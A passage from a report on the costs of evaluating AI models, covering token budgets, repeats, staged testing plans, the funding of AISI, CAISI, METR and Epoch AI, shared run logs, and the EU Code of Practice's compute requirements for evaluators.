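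A short delay has the same problem, because it saves the most when the ability being tested is spreading fastest. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a new level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Waiting three months would cut the cost of a $100,000 test to $34,000 if the ability was new, or to $68,000 if it was two years old.

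Waiting also doesn't make a particular model much cheaper to test. A $100,000 test would cost about $93,000 a year later at the 7% yearly decline that Zhu found for existing models. The large savings come from testing a cheaper model that has reached the same level. Testing that model may be enough for someone who wants to know whether any AI system can do a task, but a reviewer can't use the results to judge whether a specific new model is safe to release.

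The case for early testing is weaker if prices fall more slowly than Cottier expects, and he says it is unclear whether the decline will continue at the same pace. There is least evidence for long agent tasks, where an expensive ability might stay expensive for years. Prices may fall early on partly because developers charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman suggest this explanation but don't test it. If it is right, prices could level off once competition removes the premium, even if the ability is still too expensive for most users.

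An expensive test can also overstate what users will later be able to do cheaply if it counts a task as solved when any of 100 attempts is correct. Even if token prices fall, users will still need a way to identify the correct attempt.

Waiting for prices to fall makes more sense when the result isn't urgent. Researchers comparing older models, or checking whether a new benchmark works, can often use cheap models and lose little. A delay is harder to justify when testing for an ability that could cause serious harm, because by the time the tester could afford the test, many other people could afford to use the ability too.

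## How many evaluations a fixed budget buys

A reviewer who has to judge a new model before its release can't wait for prices to fall. The number of models the reviewer can test depends on the budget and the cost of testing each one:

**models covered = budget / (tasks × repeats × average cost per run × settings per model)**

A setting here means one model version at one effort level in one scaffold. Testing the same model at low and high effort uses two settings.

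### What $100,000 covers

Suppose a reviewer has $100,000 for model calls and 71 tasks to run, the same number as in AISI's suite of short cyber tasks. Running each task five times takes 355 runs per setting. AISI reported that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that the most expensive cost less than $60.

| Average cost per run | Cost of one setting | Settings covered | Money left over |
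|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $3,550 | 28 | $600 |
| $60 | $21,300 | 4 | $14,800 |

These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of staff, machines and grading. Only the most expensive runs on AISI's tasks approached $60, but the $60 row could describe a suite of longer tasks. Some runs will fail for technical reasons, so the reviewer should hold back part of the budget. A 20% reserve reduces the number of settings from 28 to 22.

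Testing models at several effort levels uses up the budget quickly. At $10 a run, the budget covers 28 settings, enough for five models at five effort levels each. At $60 a run, testing a single model at five effort levels costs $106,500, which is more than the budget. The average cost per run also changes with effort, sometimes severalfold, so a reviewer needs a few trial runs at each level before planning the rest.

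Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may test many of them. This can add a lot to the cost of evaluating small models. The Pythia family of 16 small open models, for example, has 154 released checkpoints per model, or 2,464 in total. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than the original training. An outside reviewer sees far fewer checkpoints, but testing an early version, a near-final version and the released model still costs three times as much as testing the released model alone.

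New releases then repeat the whole expense. If four developers each release a model every quarter, the reviewer has 16 models to test in a year:

| Plan for 16 models | Settings | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $60 a run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One effort level | 16 | $56,800 | $340,800 |
| Five effort levels | 80 | $284,000 | $1.7 million |
| Five effort levels, three checkpoints | 240 | $852,000 | $5.1 million |

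Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. He gave no breakdown, but the estimate seems reasonable given the figures in the table. A single suite costs that much if the tasks are long and the reviewer tests every model at several effort levels, and a safety review needs more than one suite.

### Many shallow tests or a few deep ones

With the same $100,000, a reviewer could test hundreds of settings briefly or two very thoroughly. The next table uses the 71-task suite and a price of 20 cents per million tokens, and assumes that the runs with a small limit use all of it:

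| Design | Cost per setting | Settings covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 million tokens, 5 runs per task | $142 | 704 |
| 50 million tokens, 1 run per task | $710 | 140 |
| 50 million tokens, 5 runs per task | $3,550 | 28 |
| 50 million tokens, 59 runs per task | $41,890 | 2 |

Tests with small token budgets miss abilities that take many tokens to show. In AISI's example, the result rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, and the 704 cheap tests would all give the lower figure. AISI points out that a rise like this could move a model across a threshold that matters for a risk assessment.

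Testing with too small a budget mostly leads reviewers to underestimate a model. If a model completes a dangerous task with 2 million tokens, the reviewer doesn't need a larger budget to show that it can. The reviewer learns much less from a failure, because the model might succeed with more tokens.

Cutting repeats does less harm than cutting tokens when the reviewer only wants an average score. With the variances used earlier for repeats, going from five runs per task to one raises the standard error from 4.9 points to 5.9 and lets the reviewer test five times as many settings. Cutting repeats does more harm when the reviewer is looking for rare successes. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success falls from 67% with five runs to 20% with one.

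Deep tests miss whatever the reviewer couldn't afford to include. On ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, so testing a model at one effort level can be misleading. AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones before them on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a reviewer who skips the tasks an earlier model solved will sometimes be wrong to assume that the new one can solve them too.

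A deep test of one subject also provides little information about others. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
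- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Dividing $100,000 equally among the four subjects leaves $25,000 for each. If every subject's test suite were as expensive as the cyber example, $25,000 would cover seven settings at $10 a run or one at $60 a run. Some subjects would cost more, since a test of manipulation may need human participants.

### A staged plan

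Instead of using one design for every model, a reviewer can screen them all cheaply and spend most of the budget on those whose first results leave doubt. Flash-HELM ranks models this way, running longer tests on those near the top. A safety reviewer would instead run longer tests on models whose scores are near a threshold or still rising when the tokens run out.

AISI says it now tests leading models at several budgets and reserves very large budgets for the hardest tasks. Similarly, under the Code of Practice, developers run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at chosen points during a model's life. They investigate further if the results warrant it, and carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

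For the 16 models in the example, a plan within $100,000 could look like this:

| Stage | Settings | Runs | Cost |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Screen every model at five effort levels | 80 | 71 tasks once, 10 million tokens, $2 a run | $11,360 |
| Test the doubtful cases in depth | 6 | 71 tasks five times, 50 million tokens, $10 a run | $21,300 |
| Test a random sample of the rest in depth | 2 | 71 tasks five times, 50 million tokens, $10 a run | $7,100 |
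| Repeat unsolved tasks for the most worrying model | 1 | 15 tasks, 54 more runs each, $60 a run | $48,600 |
| Reserve for failed runs | | | $11,640 |

Testing all 80 settings in depth would cost $284,000. The plan instead tests each at least briefly and leaves enough for 59 runs of each of the 15 tasks that the most worrying model hasn't solved. If all 59 runs of a task fail, the reviewer can rule out a success rate above about 5% on that task. A failing agent often keeps going until it reaches its limit, so the plan allows the $60 maximum for each of these runs, which together take nearly half the budget.

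The rule for choosing the doubtful cases has to allow for the small screening budget. If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, the model in AISI's example would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A reviewer who considers 30% dangerous and looks more closely only at models that score within 10 points of it would miss this model at 10 million tokens. Chance adds to the problem, since a score from one run of 71 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

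It is also hard to tell from one run of each task whether a score is still rising. One success adds 1.4 points, so a single late success can make a flat curve appear to climb. In a screening test, seeing a false rise is safer than missing a real one. The reviewer could therefore treat any success in the second half of the token budget as a reason to test further, though some of those deep tests would be unnecessary.

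The more serious mistake is missing a curve that looks flat at 10 million tokens but rises later. For example, a 10-million-token screen would have shown no completions of The Last Ones, because every model that completed it needed at least 30 million. The plan includes a random sample to catch such cases. Its two settings are too few to estimate the screen's error rate, but a late rise in either would be a reason to raise the screening budget for every setting.

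### Who can afford the tests

People who want to check a developer's results often have much less money than the developer. Ross Taylor, who runs the AI startup General Reasoning, warned in 2025 that companies were starting to report scores that took far more computation than academics could afford, so nobody outside those companies would be able to reproduce them.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, made a broader version of this argument in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026). The coalition describes cost as a barrier to accountability and says that money now limits academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists before technical ability does. One run of the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students have for a year's travel. Comparing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000.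 The coalition worries that reliable testing will end up inside the companies that build the models unless someone pays for outsiders to do it.

Cost has already limited several tests, including those for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and ARC-AGI-3. It limits universities and small nonprofits more than AISI, the richest government institute, which could afford 23,880 agent runs for a single study of token budgets.

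According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $15 million this year. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, labelled "Compute budget". That would pay to run the 71-task suite at 169 settings, at $10 a run, or to test 29 AI systems on FrontierMath Erdős at $20,400 each. The grant doesn't show Epoch AI's total spending on tests, because the same funder gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support three months later, some of which could also go to computation.

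METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. But it uses "significant free tokens" from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. Without knowing how many it uses, an outsider can't work out what METR's tests would cost at list price, or whether another group could afford to repeat them.

### Compared with the cost of training

The sums in these examples are small for an AI developer. The EvalEval article puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million and calls evaluation a "rounding error" by comparison. The most expensive plan above costs $5.1 million for 16 models, or about $320,000 each, which is 0.3% to 0.6% of the training cost.

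This is a good argument that developers could pay for thorough tests, but a university group that wants to check the result can't draw on the developer's training budget. Testing one model for $320,000 would also use more than half of Epoch AI's compute grant.

In some areas of research, testing a model design costs more than training a single model. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets for models that simulate physical systems such as fluids and exploding stars. Training one such model takes 12 hours on an H100 processor, or about $30 at the EvalEval article's price. Testing a new design on the full collection takes 80 training runs, or about $2,400. These models are very different from language models, but they show why comparing evaluation costs with the cost of training the largest models can be misleading.

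### Compute or staff as the tighter limit

A well-funded organisation may find it harder to hire people than to get compute. The best evidence is a 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, of what CAISI would need for the work the government has assigned it. IFP spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with those of similar institutes.

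IFP estimated that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Each technical employee costs about $350,000, including overheads. IFP sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and outside contracts at 10%. If the $84 million includes both compute and contracts, compute accounts for about $5.7 million, or 7% of the total.

The same share of CAISI's current $15 million would be about $1 million, enough for 281 settings of the example suite at $10 a run or 46 at $60. But the 8% is a planning assumption, and IFP doesn't report what CAISI actually spends on model calls.

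Reading the results takes much of the staff time. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a task properly, reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

A rough calculation shows how the cost of reading compares with the cost of the runs. Testing one model at five effort levels with the 71-task suite produces 1,775 transcripts. At $350,000 for 1,800 hours of work a year, an employee costs about $194 an hour:

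| Share of transcripts read, 10 minutes each | Hours | Staff cost | Model calls at $10 a run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 296 | $57,500 | $17,750 |
| One in ten | 30 | $5,750 | $17,750 |

Reading every transcript costs more than three times as much as the runs, and reading a tenth of them costs about a third as much as the runs. Ten minutes per transcript is also a guess, and a run of 50 million tokens could take much longer to understand. At $60 a run, the model calls would cost $106,500, more than reading every transcript for ten minutes.

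Two other sources point to staff as the main limit. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a fundraising post that the "central constraint" on the organisation's research was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, who could earn far more at AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter supported expanding the EU AI Office's safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models, to 100 staff, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The statement doesn't mention a shortage of computation.

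METR's experience is a poor guide to what limits groups that pay for their own tokens, because METR gets its computation free and so is limited by something else. A university group may have students who can read transcripts but no money for the runs.

The balance could also shift, because the amount of compute a safety test can put to good use may be growing faster than an institute can add staff. If the hardest tasks need eight times as many tokens next year, as in one of the earlier projections, running the same number of them would raise a $5.7 million compute budget to about $46 million at flat prices. That would be more than half of the total budget IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs.

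### Free credits from developers

A developer can lower an outside tester's bill most quickly by providing free access. The tester can then choose a token budget without worrying about the price of each run, and the $100,000 in the example could instead pay for more than three months of a technical employee's time.

Free access also makes the tester depend on the company it is assessing. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provided it continuously, not just for particular evaluations. Even if a company makes no threats, a tester that relies on this access for all its research has a reason to avoid a dispute that might end it.

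METR's safeguards include a conflict-of-interest policy and a commitment to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports on companies. Barnes's post said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. Its current rules exclude donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but METR still receives free tokens.

Epoch AI has a closer commercial relationship with developers. It lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI among its paid work and has also worked for OpenAI. It says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project, and that it discloses sponsorship and data-access agreements with companies. Readers can use such disclosures to judge the conflict of interest, but they can't see which tests a group decided not to run.

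Credits also influence which models get tested. One company's credits can't be used on a competitor's models, so a group that depends on credits will find it easier to test models from companies that provide them. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes. That would make testers less dependent on any one company, although all the companies could still stop contributing at the same time.

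### Public funding

Public money avoids the dependence on developers, and the amounts under discussion in the United States are large compared with the cost of the tests:

| Proposal for CAISI | Yearly amount |
|---|---:|
| Current funding | about $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million |
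| Draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million |

An increase of $5 million, the smallest in the table, would pay for more than 1,400 settings of the 71-task suite at $10 a run if all of it went to model calls, but most would probably go to staff. Hiring may take longer than getting the money. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new name, none of the centre's teams was hiring in September 2026. The page also describes work on fast, large-scale evaluations and more accurate comparisons of cost efficiency, so the centre is working on ways to get more from each test.

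A public institute can also lose its independence to the government that funds it. According to Transformer, in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Unpublished results may still inform officials, but they don't help the academics and journalists who can't afford their own tests. Transformer also reports that companies have no legal duty to listen to CAISI, which a larger budget wouldn't change.

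Public computing centres would help only with models whose weights are public. A university with access to a government supercomputer can run such a model without paying per token. A closed model runs only on machines its developer controls or approves, so testing it still requires credits or cash.

### Sharing run logs

Different groups often pay to run the same test. A developer evaluates its model, and then an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each repeat part of the work. They usually can't build on the earlier runs because the developer published only a score.

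The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a standard format for recording a test, software that checks whether the records are complete, and converters for results from common tools such as Inspect. Dozens of contributors had added results by April 2026.

Sharing results can save other researchers a lot of computation. For NAS-Bench-101, an older machine learning project, researchers used more than 100 years of processor time to train a large collection of small neural networks, then published how well each one performed. Others could then look up results that would otherwise have taken between 1 and more than 100 processor hours per comparison. This worked because the collection of networks was fixed, whereas language models change from year to year, and a log of last year's results can't show how this year's models will perform.

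Shared logs can also turn duplicate tests into useful data. If four groups each run PaperBench once on the same model with the same scaffold, together they spend about $38,000 and publish four scores. If they also shared full logs, they would have four repeats of each paper and a measure of how much the results vary. If they coordinated before starting, one group could run the test and the other three could spend their combined $28,500 on something new.

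The coalition seems too optimistic in claiming that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. Doing so would halve the cost per use, while Ndzomga's rule already shortens most agent benchmarks by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. But the two methods can work together, and sharing logs doesn't require anyone to drop the hardest tasks.

Sharing is riskier for tests of dangerous abilities. A complete log of a successful cyberattack could help an attacker, and published tasks can end up in the training data of later models. AISI keeps many of its tasks private. Institutes could exchange logs, as AISI says it does with its work on token budgets, but the public wouldn't see them. A developer's log also doesn't replace an independent test, because outsiders have to trust that the developer recorded every run and chose reasonable settings. Repeating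 a random sample of the runs would be a cheaper check than repeating all of them.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Rules could make even reluctant developers pay for adequate tests. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers to give evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets", enough for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". These correspond closely to token budgets, time and repeats, the main costs in agent tests.

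The commitment covers outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff. Developers also provide enough people and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. They may not store or analyse the outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

The Code does not specify an amount of money, number of tokens or number of repeats, so it cannot settle a disagreement between a developer who considers $1,000 of compute adequate and an evaluator who wants $100,000. It is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.

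Another provision requires developers to get the best performance they can from a model during a test, for example by adjusting how much computation it uses to answer. At a minimum, they must match what "misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario could achieve. On a plain reading, the budget should depend on what an attacker could spend. If a criminal group could put $10,000 into one attack, a test that stops at $10 per run would be hard to defend. But running each of the 71 tasks once at $10,000 would cost $710,000, so developers would have a strong reason to argue about which attackers are realistic.

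The duty to use outside evaluators also has exceptions. It doesn't apply if a developer searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to find qualified evaluators. The developer then has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer can also skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. Two models that score the same on a short test can score very differently at 50 million tokens. The Code limits this danger by also requiring that the developer foresee no materially different risk and know of no other change in ability that would raise the risk. A model could still qualify, however, because nobody had paid for the test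 that would have revealed the difference.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance another way, without making the Code's promise of compute budgets for outside evaluators.
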